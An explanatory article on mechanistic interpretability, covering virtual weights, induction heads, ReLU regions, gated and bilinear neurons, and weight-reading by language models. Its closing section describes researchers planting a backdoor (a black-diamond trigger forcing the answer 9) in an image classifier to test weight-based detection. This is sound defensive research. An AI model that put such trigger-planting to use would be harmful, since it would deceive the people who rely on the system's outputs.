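# Why activation functions, normalization and superposition make it hard to read explanations from a neural network's weights

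## What it takes to read a network's computation from its weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. Running the network on an input produces activations, the intermediate results of the calculation, which vary with the input. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out from the weights and activations what procedure a trained network follows, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

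Weight-based reading means deriving what a network computes from its weights, without running it on data. Because the weights are the same for every input, an explanation that really follows from them holds for every input, including those nobody has tried. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study of a very small transformer, calls such a description "context-independent" and compares it to reading a computer program. Such a description would be useful in practice because developers keep discovering abilities and faults in large models long after training.

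An explanation based on a network's activations covers only the inputs that somebody ran. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), researchers found that the sentences that most activated a neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model, seemed to share a simple theme. When they repeated the search on other collections of text, the same neuron seemed to stand for something different each time. Circuits, the subsets of a network's components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, have a similar weakness. For example, *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that a circuit found with photographs of crocodiles on land may do poorly on crocodiles in water. Some of this variation is probably superficial, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits that carry out the same computation. But it is hard to tell from activations alone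 which variation is superficial.

Another limit of activations is that knowing these intermediate results does not by itself explain the computation that produced them. This limit is central to the case for studying weights in *Paper Summary*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire.

### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

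Between input and output, each position has a running vector called the residual stream. An embedding matrix converts the token into the stream's starting value. Each component then "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix to get an input, does its calculation, and "writes" the result by adding it back to the stream. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits.

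Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes an attention pattern, a set of numbers that determine how much information to take from each earlier position, and adds that information together. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get one number per neuron, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. A normalization step rescales the stream's values before they enter an attention head or MLP.

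### Where reading works

If a network consisted only of matrices, with no nonlinear functions, normalization or attention, the direct effect of an earlier component on a later one would be a product of matrices, the same for every input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls these products virtual weights because they act like direct connections between two components, however many layers separate them. If the earlier component writes along a single direction and the later one reads along a single direction, the virtual weight is the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

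Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions. Component A writes the vector (2, 1) for each unit of its output, component B reads with (1, −1), and component C reads with (1, −2). The virtual weight from A to B is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and the weight from A to C is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0.

Now let the other components have put (5, 7) into the stream. With A switched off, B reads 5 − 7 = −2. With A's output at 3, the stream becomes (11, 10) and B reads 1. The difference is 3, which is A's output times the virtual weight, and it would be 3 whatever the stream held before. C reads −9 in both cases. "A has no direct effect on C" is therefore a statement about all possible inputs, and one line of arithmetic establishes it. (A may still influence C by way of B, if B writes something that C reads. A full account has to add up all such routes.)

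The example also shows why researchers multiply the matrices out rather than inspect them as stored. If the whole stream is rotated by 90 degrees, A writes (−1, 2) and B reads with (1, 1). The stored numbers are different, but the inner product is still 1 and the network behaves exactly as before, so the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own.

The simplest transformer has no layers, only an embedding matrix and an unembedding matrix. Multiplying the two gives a table with a score for every pair of tokens, and this table determines the model's whole behaviour. The best such a model can do is approximate how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack", and anyone can look up the score for a pair in the table.

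Adding a single layer of attention heads makes the model nonlinear, because the attention pattern depends on the input, but the model remains readable. Elhage and colleagues split each head into two fixed tables over pairs of tokens. The query-key (QK) table gives the score for how strongly one token attends to another, and the output-value (OV) table gives the effect of that attention on the logits. If the attention patterns recorded on some text are held fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens.

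This split limits what a head can do on any text. Suppose that when "keep" appears earlier in a sentence, one head raises the probability of both "in mind" and "at bay". The QK table pairs "keep" with "in" and "at", and the OV table pairs "keep" with "mind" and "bay". The head cannot store which ending belongs with which preposition, so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models. Someone could observe these errors in the model's output without learning why they had to occur.

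Even here, the amount to read is a problem. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to that of someone looking at a giant linear regression, who understands how it works but can't hold all of it in their head.

### Features, and why neurons are often the wrong units

A virtual weight is informative only if we can interpret the two things it connects. Neurons seem like natural candidates for interpretable units because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which sets neurons apart from other directions in the same space. In image models, some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that this seems to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic,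 meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A large weight into a polysemantic neuron is hard to interpret because it could be part of how the neuron responds to any one or several of those things.

Researchers therefore prefer to study features. A feature is a direction in activation space that they take to represent one interpretable property, such as the direction in which the vectors for "king" and "queen" differ. This definition is loose, and a satisfactory one is hard to give, according to the 2022 paper. A feature may correspond to a single neuron, but it usually spreads over many.

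The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced it in tiny networks trained to compress a list of features into a narrow layer and then recover it. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were always active, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the five features were equally important and each was active only one time in twenty, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere, so one active feature looks like faint activity in others. Features that are rarely active are seldom active together, and a nonlinear function can remove the faint signals.

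A purely linear model cannot cut off the interference between features, and the paper shows that storing extra features is then never worth the interference. Linear networks are therefore unusually easy to read, because their connections are fixed and they have no reason to crowd their features. Real transformers have strong reason to crowd theirs, because their neurons must all communicate through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. By the 2021 framework's count, the neurons in the layers before the middle of a 50-layer model outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

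Once a network's features have been identified, the inner product from the two-dimensional example becomes useful again. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders, which are wide substitutes trained to reproduce an MLP's output through a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. One transcoder feature's contribution to a later one is its activation, which changes with the input, times the fixed inner product of the vector it writes and the vector the later feature reads. The paper uses these inner products to describe features by the tokens that should trigger them. For features that depend on single tokens, the descriptions matched or beat those from activation-based methods.

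The procedure counted only connections far stronger than the rest, because weaker ones were hard to tell from noise. The weights alone were not enough, so a final step ran the network to discard tokens that failed to activate the feature. Many features depend on context, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that connections read from weights can be misleading for those features.

### Checking an explanation against the weights

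Most explanations begin with observations of a network running on some examples, rather than with its weights. The researcher forms an idea of the mechanism and then wants to know whether it holds in general. To check it against the weights, the researcher works out which connections the network must contain if the explanation is right, computes the corresponding matrix products, and sees whether those connections are present.

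The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and the current token is A, the head raises the probability of B. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in two-layer attention-only models and proposed a mechanism. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token, so each position stores information about the token before it. At the current A, the induction head attends to an earlier position that stores A as its previous token. The token at that position is B, and the head copies it.

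The mechanism has testable implications for the weights:

- The part of the induction head that decides which positions to attend to must read what the previous-token head writes. The product of the two matrices should then be larger than for random matrices of the same shape. The paper calls this K-composition.
- That product must match like with like, so that A finds a record of A and not of something else.
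- The head's OV table must copy, which means that attending to a token raises that same token's logit.

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to measure matching and copying. An eigenvector of a table is a combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. Mostly positive eigenvalues mean that groups of tokens raise their own scores, whereas a random table has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. All the induction heads were strongly positive on both measures.

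The signs are real evidence, even though the heads were first picked out for their large K-composition, because a large product need not be a positive one. They are not proof, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy. The check is still broader evidence than the attention patterns they displayed on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, which they said could not give high confidence about the heads' behaviour in general.

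Language models can now do this kind of analysis. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) showed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can tell from raw weights what a small network learned to do. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the core of the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In one experiment, Claude received the four middle layers of small transformers, including the MLPs but not the embedding or unembedding. It could calculate with the weights but not run the network. In all 15 sessions, it identified the head that copies repeated text, using the same matrix products as the 2021 framework, although the prompt didn't suggest them.

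It did worse where its expectations were wrong. It never found the strongest previous-token head in one model because it had concluded that such heads must be in the first layer. It also answered "English" every time it was asked which language a model had learned, though the models had learned Python, romanised Japanese and English. GPT-6 Astra had answered the language question correctly in all six attempts on similar networks, so the errors probably came from the reader rather than the weights.

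*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) presents a benchmark of small networks, which the model under test may run at most 50 times. GPT-6 Astra solved all 40 reading tasks where the weights and the task statement fix the answer, such as finding the highest output that a six-layer network with nonlinear neurons can reach. It solved 65 of the 126 reading tasks where the answer depended on the network's behaviour on real data that the model never received. So nonlinearity alone does not make it impossible to get exact answers about a small network. But while the weights determine what a network would do with each input, they contain no direct record of which inputs it will receive.

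### What the clean cases leave out

Much of the 2021 framework's clarity comes from what it leaves out. Elhage and colleagues removed the MLPs from their models because they had had much less success understanding them, and called this "a major weakness of our work". MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also interact with MLPs, so less than the remaining third can be understood without them. Elhage and colleagues also left out normalization, reasoning that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". Their models have at most two layers, while GPT-3 has 96.

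Putting the missing parts back, at realistic size, brings in four obstacles:

- Activation functions and gates multiply a neuron's output by a factor that depends on the input, or switch it off, so no single number describes the neuron's effect.
- Normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of its own size, so the effect of each component depends on what all the others have written.
- Superposition gives features overlapping directions, which creates interference weights, connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour.
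- Depth multiplies the number of paths from input to output, until nobody can go through them one by one.

How serious each obstacle is depends on its source. It may be a worst-case result, which shows that someone can construct a network no reader could interpret but doesn't show that training ever produces one. It may come from a design choice in current architectures that designers could change with some loss of performance. Or it may result from compression, in which case any network that packs many features into few dimensions will have the problem in some form, whatever its architecture.

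## How activation functions and gates make a neuron's effect depend on the input

Virtual weights are exact only when nothing nonlinear lies between two components. MLPs contain nonlinear functions, so how much of a change passes through a neuron depends on the rest of the input.

The simplest of these functions is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron might have two inputs with weights (1, −1) and an output weight of 2. For the input (3, 1), the weighted sum is 3 − 1 = 2. ReLU keeps the 2, and the output weight doubles it to 4. If the first input rises by 1, the sum becomes 3 and the output becomes 6. The output rises by 2, which is the product of the weights on the path from the first input to the output (1 × 2).

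At the input (1, 3), the same neuron's reading is −2 and its output is 0. The same step, raising the first input by 1, changes the reading to −1 but leaves the output at 0. The effect can also fall in between. At (1, 1.5), the step raises the reading from −0.5 to 0.5 and the output from 0 to 1. Someone with only the weights could tell that the effect of this step lies between 0 and 2, but would need the input to work out the exact value.

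### The on/off matrix

The same bookkeeping works for a whole layer. Let the rows of a matrix W_in be the neurons' reading weights, and the columns of W_out their output vectors. A ReLU layer then computes

W_out D(x) W_in x

where x is the input and D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron whose reading is positive and a 0 for each of the others. (Many layers also add a constant, called a bias, to each reading. It moves the point at which a neuron switches on but doesn't affect the argument.)

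Without D(x), the two weight matrices would multiply into a single table of virtual weights, each linking one input to one output. With D(x), each entry is still a sum of fixed terms, a neuron's reading weight times its output weight, but the sum includes only the neurons that x turns on.

The weights also determine the rule for D(x), since a neuron is on exactly when the product of its row of W_in with x is positive. For any single input, we can compute D(x) and multiply the matrices into one, but no single matrix works for all inputs.

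When layers are stacked, even the sign of an input's effect on a neuron can change. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) gives an example network with one input x and three neurons. Neurons a and b compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(1 − x), and neuron c computes ReLU(4a + 2b − 3). The route from x to c through a has weight 1 × 4 = 4, and the route through b has weight −1 × 2 = −2. A reader who added these two weights would conclude that raising x by 1 raises c by 2.

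That is true only for x between ½ and 1, where all three neurons are on. Above 1, b is off and the effect is +4. Between −½ and ½, c is off and the effect is 0. Below −½, a is off and the effect is −2, the opposite of what you would expect from summing the weights.

### One linear map for each pattern

A ReLU network is linear (up to an added constant) wherever its on/off pattern stays the same, so everything in the previous section about products of matrices applies there. The network therefore divides its input space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, and applies one linear map in each. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed using these polytopes as units of explanation in place of neurons or directions. Each first-layer neuron contributes one flat boundary, with the neuron on at one side and off at the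 other. Boundaries from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones.

For a small network, working through the patches can give a complete explanation. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with inputs x and y, two layers of three neurons, and one output. Six neurons have 64 possible on/off patterns, but only seven occur in this network, and those seven produce only three formulas: 0, −x and −y. The whole network computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), a formula that comes from the weights alone and holds for every input.

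The problem is that the number of regions grows quickly as neurons are added. With two inputs, each neuron's boundary is a straight line. One line makes two regions, and a second line that crosses it makes four. A third line can cross the other two at two points, which divide it into three pieces. Each piece cuts one region in two, adding three regions. Three neurons therefore make at most seven regions, although they have eight on/off patterns. For example, if the neurons switch on when x > 0, when y > 0 and when x + y < −1, they can never all be on together.

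In general, one layer of n neurons with d inputs has at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s neurons out of n. For three neurons and two inputs this gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. For 100 neurons and ten inputs it gives about 19 trillion.

Each additional layer cuts the existing regions further, and it cuts each one differently because each region reaches it through its own linear map, as the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains. The number of regions cannot exceed 2 to the power of the total number of neurons, and it usually stays well below that because patterns in one layer rule out patterns in the next. For example, if only one neuron in a layer is on, the layer's output lies along a line, which two neurons in the next layer can cut into at most three pieces. A realistic network still has too many regions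 to examine one at a time, and Stargalla and colleagues prove that even counting them exactly is intractable in general.

The number of regions would matter less if most of them computed nearly the same function. Two regions that share a boundary differ only in whether one neuron is on, so Black and colleagues expect neighbouring regions to have similar linear maps and similar meanings. They found some support for this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When they grouped tokens with similar on/off patterns, ignoring the sizes of the activations, some groups had a clear theme, such as words for groups of patients in medical trials. In an image classifier, boundaries were denser between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. The difference was small, but it did not appear in an untrained network.

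Other results in the same paper make the regions look less important. Black and colleagues used a standard factorisation method to extract directions from GPT-2 Small's activations, and these directions mostly kept one meaning across many regions. They also expected a classifier's answer to change where boundaries were dense. When they scaled up an image's activations, the answer changed, for example from cougar to cheetah, but often where boundaries were sparse. They were unsure whether the polytope view was worth adopting, because it replaces directions that hold everywhere with directions that hold only locally.

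The description of the network as a patchwork of regions is exact, but it probably makes the practical problem look worse than it is. A network could have trillions of regions and still treat most directions in much the same way in all of them. You can't easily tell from a particular network's weights whether it does this.

### Gated neurons

Most current language models don't use ReLU neurons. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, describe gated linear units, and especially the variant called SwiGLU, as the default in modern large language models. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, a gate vector and an input vector. It computes

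Swish(gate reading) × input reading

and writes that multiple of its output vector to the residual stream. Swish(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)), a smoothed version of ReLU that is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. The Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use SwiGLU. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which replaces Swish with a similar curve called GELU.

Suppose a neuron's gate reading is 4, so Swish gives about 3.93. If its input reading is +2, the neuron writes about +7.9 times its output vector. If its input reading is −2, it writes about −7.9 times that vector. A ReLU neuron can add its output vector or write nothing, but a gated neuron can also subtract it. If adding the output vector raises the probability of "review", the same neuron lowers that probability in contexts where its input reading is negative, even when the gate reading is still 4.

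The gate can also reverse the sign, because Swish is slightly negative for negative numbers, with a minimum of about −0.28. With a gate reading of −1 and an input reading of +2, the neuron writes about −0.54 times its output vector.

The formula W_out D(x) W_in x still describes a gated layer if W_in holds the input vectors and the diagonal of D(x) holds the Swish values. But these values vary continuously, so the possible linear maps no longer form a finite list. A change in the residual stream can also change the gate reading. If the gate reading rises from 4 to 5, its Swish value rises by about 1.04. The neuron's output then changes by about +2.1 if the input reading is +2, and by about −2.1 if it is −2. The effect through the gate vector therefore has no fixed sign or size.

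Designers chose gates because they improve performance. According to Lyu and colleagues, the benefit comes mainly from faster training. They derived this mathematically for two-layer networks, and in their experiments with models including GPT-2, gating barely changed the gap between training loss and loss on new data. If the same is true of the largest models, giving up gates would mainly make training slower.

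### What the weight vectors still reveal

The gate's value depends on the input, but a neuron's three vectors and the angles between them are fixed. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, used these angles to classify every neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They measured each angle by its cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

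A neuron's class depends on two cosines. The cosine between the input and output vectors shows whether the neuron adds more of what it reads or removes some of it. Only the size of the cosine between the gate and output vectors matters, because flipping the signs of both the input and output vectors changes this cosine's sign but not the neuron's behaviour. Gerstner and Schütze treated any cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 as roughly zero. The last column of the table gives each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, an open model.

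| Class | Input–output cosine | Gate–output cosine (size) | Typical effect when the gate is open | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | Adds more of the direction that opened the gate | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | roughly 0 | Strengthens the input direction, whichever sign it has, if a separate condition holds | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | Reduces the direction that opened the gate | 0.2% |
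| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | roughly 0 | Weakens the input direction, whichever sign it has, if a separate condition holds | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | roughly 0 | above 0.5 | Adds or subtracts the gate direction, in proportion to the input reading | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | roughly 0 | roughly 0 | Writes a direction unlike either one it reads | 54.6% |

These alignments can't be due to chance, because more than 120,000 of OLMo-7B's neurons have an input–output cosine above 0.5, while two random vectors in the model's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 0.016.

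The mix of classes also changes with depth in a similar way in all 12 models. The median input–output cosine is positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, and the share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. In the last layers, the relatively few neurons that write along a direction they read tend to be proportional change or depletion neurons.

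Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related information, such as Dublin when the text mentions Ireland, and that the later ones remove information not needed to predict the next token. This fits other researchers' findings about those layers, but Gerstner and Schütze left the ablation experiments that would test it to future work.

The class names are approximate. An enrichment neuron usually doesn't just write back the direction it reads. When the cosine between its output vector and that direction is 0.5, for example, the two are 60 degrees apart, and three quarters of the output vector's squared length is perpendicular to that direction.

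A cosine near zero can mislead in the other direction, by making a neuron look conditional when its condition is nearly the same as its input. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) is the direction for "well", a neuron with these two reading vectors checks for "well" twice. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and suggest that it makes a neuron more selective. If both vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would activate positively on half the plane. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), both coordinates must be positive for the neuron to activate positively with its gate properly open, which limits it to a quarter of the plane.

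### When the neuron fires, and how strongly

Cosines between a neuron's own vectors cannot show how often its gate opens, how large its activations are, or which sign they have more often, because these depend on the inputs.

In one case study, Gerstner and Schütze examined neuron 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B, a depletion neuron whose output vector points away from the word "again". Its gate and input vectors point in roughly opposite directions (cosine −0.72), so when the gate is open, the input reading should usually be negative, which would make the neuron's activation negative. But when they ran the model on 20 million tokens, the neuron often activated positively. Its largest positive activation was 5.1, and its most negative was −3.5.

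The same neuron sometimes does the opposite of what its class implies. On the word "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, the gate reading is slightly below zero and the input reading is positive. Their product is a small negative activation, which raises the score of "again", although a depletion neuron should lower it. Researchers had often treated Swish and GELU as essentially ReLU, but that approximation would hide this effect because ReLU outputs zero when the gate reading is negative.

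Gate use is also very uneven. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, Ge, Yang and Nie (2026) measured it in small language models they had trained. In a SwiGLU model with 30 million parameters, only about 5% of gate readings were above 0.88, but they accounted for about 55% of the total squared size of the neurons' activations. Removing this part of the gate's response from the trained model raised its loss from about 3.55 to 4.51.

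Models trained from scratch with a gate function that peaks at 0.88 and then falls back towards zero ended within about 0.1% of the SwiGLU models' loss, at both 9 and 30 million parameters. A trained network can therefore depend heavily on strong gate readings that another network learns to do without. These models were tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones, but the formula for a gate is clearly a poor guide to how a network uses it.

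### Finer readings of gated neurons

Two papers from 2026 extract more information from a gated neuron's weights than a class label. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to split each weight vector into the topics it mixes. If a vector has a single clear topic, the unembedding matrix gives a few tokens extreme scores and the rest scores close to the average. The scores for a mixed vector look more like a bell curve. Their method, ROTATE, searches near the original vector for directions whose token scores are more extreme, sets aside the tokens it has found, and repeats the search 50 times.

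The search uses no data and never runs the model, but the directions it finds correspond to separate parts of the neuron's behaviour. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed one of these directions from a gate vector, the neuron's activation fell towards zero on text that matched the direction and barely changed on other text.

Describing the directions in words was harder. To test a description, the researchers had a language model write text that matched it and checked whether this text activated the neuron more than neutral text did. Between 58% and 71% of the directions passed in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 46% to 47% passed in Gemma-2-2B. Random directions passed 17% to 25% of the time. The descriptions also relied on more than the weights, because the language model that wrote them saw examples of text that matched each direction as well as its top tokens.

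When they described whole neurons, Avrahamy and colleagues wrote one description for positive activations and another for negative ones, since the sign comes from the input vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, take this further and treat every gated neuron as two features. When the gate is wide open, Swish(g) is close to g, so the neuron roughly computes g × u, where g is the gate reading and u is the input reading. By ordinary algebra,

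g × u = ¼ [(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

With g = 4 and u = 2, this is ¼ (36 − 4) = 8. With u = −2, it is ¼ (4 − 36) = −8. A large positive activation therefore comes mainly from the sum of the two readings, which is the reading along a fixed vector, the input vector plus the gate vector. A large negative activation comes mainly from their difference, which is the reading along the input vector minus the gate vector. A neuron's gate and input vectors are usually nearly perpendicular, so their sum and difference are too. One neuron can thus respond to two unrelated things and write opposite vectors for them.

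This recovers much of the simplicity of a ReLU neuron, with one direction in and one direction out, but only for strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept about the 50 strongest activations in each layer and set the others to zero. With a small trained linear correction, the simplified model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model built from transcoders did. Single neurons were also about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder over a wider range. Shabalin and Piotrowski still had to run the model to find out which neurons were among the strongest on a given token.

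## Replacing the activation function with something that can be read

The product g × u in the last section only approximates a gated neuron, because the gate reading first passes through Swish. Without Swish, the product is exact, and a fixed formula gives the layer's output for every input. This design, called a bilinear layer, requires training or retraining the network. Researchers who want to understand an existing model can instead approximate its MLPs, either with a polynomial calculated from the weights or with a transcoder trained on the model's activations.

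### Bilinear layers

A neuron in a bilinear layer has two reading vectors, w and v. It computes

(w · x)(v · x)

where w · x is the inner product of w with the input x, and writes that multiple of its output vector. Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum over pairs of input coordinates, in which the product xᵢxⱼ has the coefficient wᵢvⱼ. Each neuron therefore has a square table of coefficients, and stacking the tables of all the neurons gives a three-way array, or third-order tensor.

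Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed how to read this tensor. They start from an output direction with a known meaning, such as the direction that raises an image classifier's score for the digit 5. They weight each neuron's table by how far its output vector points in that direction, then add the tables to get a matrix Q. The layer's output in the chosen direction is the sum of Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of inputs i and j.

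Because xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, we can replace Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ with their average, which makes Q symmetric without changing the output. A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … at right angles to each other. If we scale them to length 1, the output is

λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

where λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues. Each term depends on the input's reading along one fixed direction.

For example, take a layer with inputs x and y and two neurons. The first has reading vectors (1, 0) and (1, 4), so it computes x(x + 4y) = x² + 4xy. The second has (0, 1) twice and computes y². If both write with weight 1 in the chosen direction, the output is x² + 4xy + y², and the symmetric matrix is

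| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | 1 | 2 |
| **y** | 2 | 1 |

Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue −1. The output is therefore

1.5(x + y)² − 0.5(x − y)²

At the input (3, 1) the neurons give 21 and 1, and the formula gives the same total, 24 − 2 = 22. The formula also shows that the output is large when x and y have the same sign and that the difference between them lowers it, which neither neuron's weights show separately. For every input, the eigenvalues limit the output to between −1 and 3 times the input's squared length.

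The effect of a single input still depends on the others. Raising x by 1 changes the output by 2x + 4y + 1, which is 11 at (3, 1) but only 3 at (3, −1). A fixed number can therefore describe the effect of each pair of inputs, but not the effect of x alone. Because of the squares, an eigenvector also responds equally to a pattern and to its negative, so (−3, −1) gives 22 as well.

### Eigenvectors in trained models

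Pearce and colleagues first tried the method on one-layer networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom curve. In *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and Rigg kept only ten eigenvectors per digit in a similar network, and its accuracy fell by less than 1%.

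The eigenvectors also showed that networks trained without added noise gave large weights to pixels near the edge of the image, which are nearly always blank. Without running the network, Pearce and colleagues used this to build a pattern covering only these edge pixels that made it misread digits.

Another test used a task from a public interpretability challenge. The classifier had to answer "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1, or that picture's negative. Earlier solvers combined several methods and needed the dataset and a hint. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, a single eigenvector dominated, and it looked like the target picture. The network also accepted the negative because it squares the dot product of the image and the eigenvector, which removes the sign. The method does not work on the challenge's original network, which was not bilinear.

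Language models are harder because a middle layer has no ready-made output directions like those for the ten digits. Pearce and colleagues took directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a small number of active features. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, they found a feature that raises the probability of words like "good" and "safe" after a negation. Its matrix had large entries where a negation feature was paired with a feature that predicts negative words. The entries for either kind of feature paired with itself were close to zero, so the output feature needs both.

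The feature behaves like the product xy, which is large only when both inputs are. The matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and their terms roughly cancel when a sentiment feature appears without a negation. The two terms alone correlated with the feature's real activation at 0.66 overall and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but they also tested many features in models of up to 335 million parameters. With two eigenvectors per feature, most correlations were above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active, and correlations were generally lower on other inputs.

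The result depended heavily on the autoencoder. In one layer, training the autoencoder for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. An autoencoder that seems almost fully trained, judging by its reconstruction error, can therefore still supply poor directions. The autoencoder also has to be trained on activations, so for deep language models this method does not rely on the weights alone.

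### What bilinear layers cost

Leaving out Swish seems to raise the loss only slightly, at least in small models. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models on equal amounts of data and got a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. SwiGLU could match the bilinear result with 6% less training data. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs (2026) trained models of about 500 million parameters and compared how much data they needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Models with bilinear layers needed about as much as models with SwiGLU layers. Making the attention patterns polynomial as well raised the amount by about 4%. At the size of GPT-2 Small, the polynomial variants did much worse, which Riggs attributes to training settings tuned for standard attention. Riggs estimates that polynomial attention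 is between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention. Nobody has published a comparison at the scale of today's leading models.

Existing models can also be converted. Swish has an adjustable form, z / (1 + e^(−βz)), which is the usual function at β = 1 and the straight line z/2 at β = 0. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than a copy's that had kept Swish and trained for just as long, and the gap was still closing. The extra 400 million tokens are about 0.01% of the 3 trillion that TinyLlama was originally trained on. But the conversion changes the weights, so an explanation of the converted model may not hold for the original.

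Networks built only from bilinear parts can be compared in ways that are impossible with ordinary networks. Such a network's output is a polynomial in its input, although the degree rises quickly with depth. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use the fact that the symmetric form of the weight tensor completely determines this polynomial. Two networks with the same symmetric tensor therefore compute the same function on all inputs, even if their stored weights look different.

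They tested a similarity measure based on this by planting a backdoor in a classifier of house numbers. A small black diamond in the corner made the classifier answer 9 in 96% of cases, while its accuracy on normal images stayed at 81%. They scored each measure by how sharply it separated versions of the network from before and after the change:

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
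| Stored weights, compared directly | 0.15 |
| Weight tensor | 0.24 |
| Weight tensor, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last measure gives the clearest signal, but using it requires already knowing the trigger. The tensor measure needs no images, but it weights differences by their size on random Gaussian inputs, which may not match their importance on real inputs.

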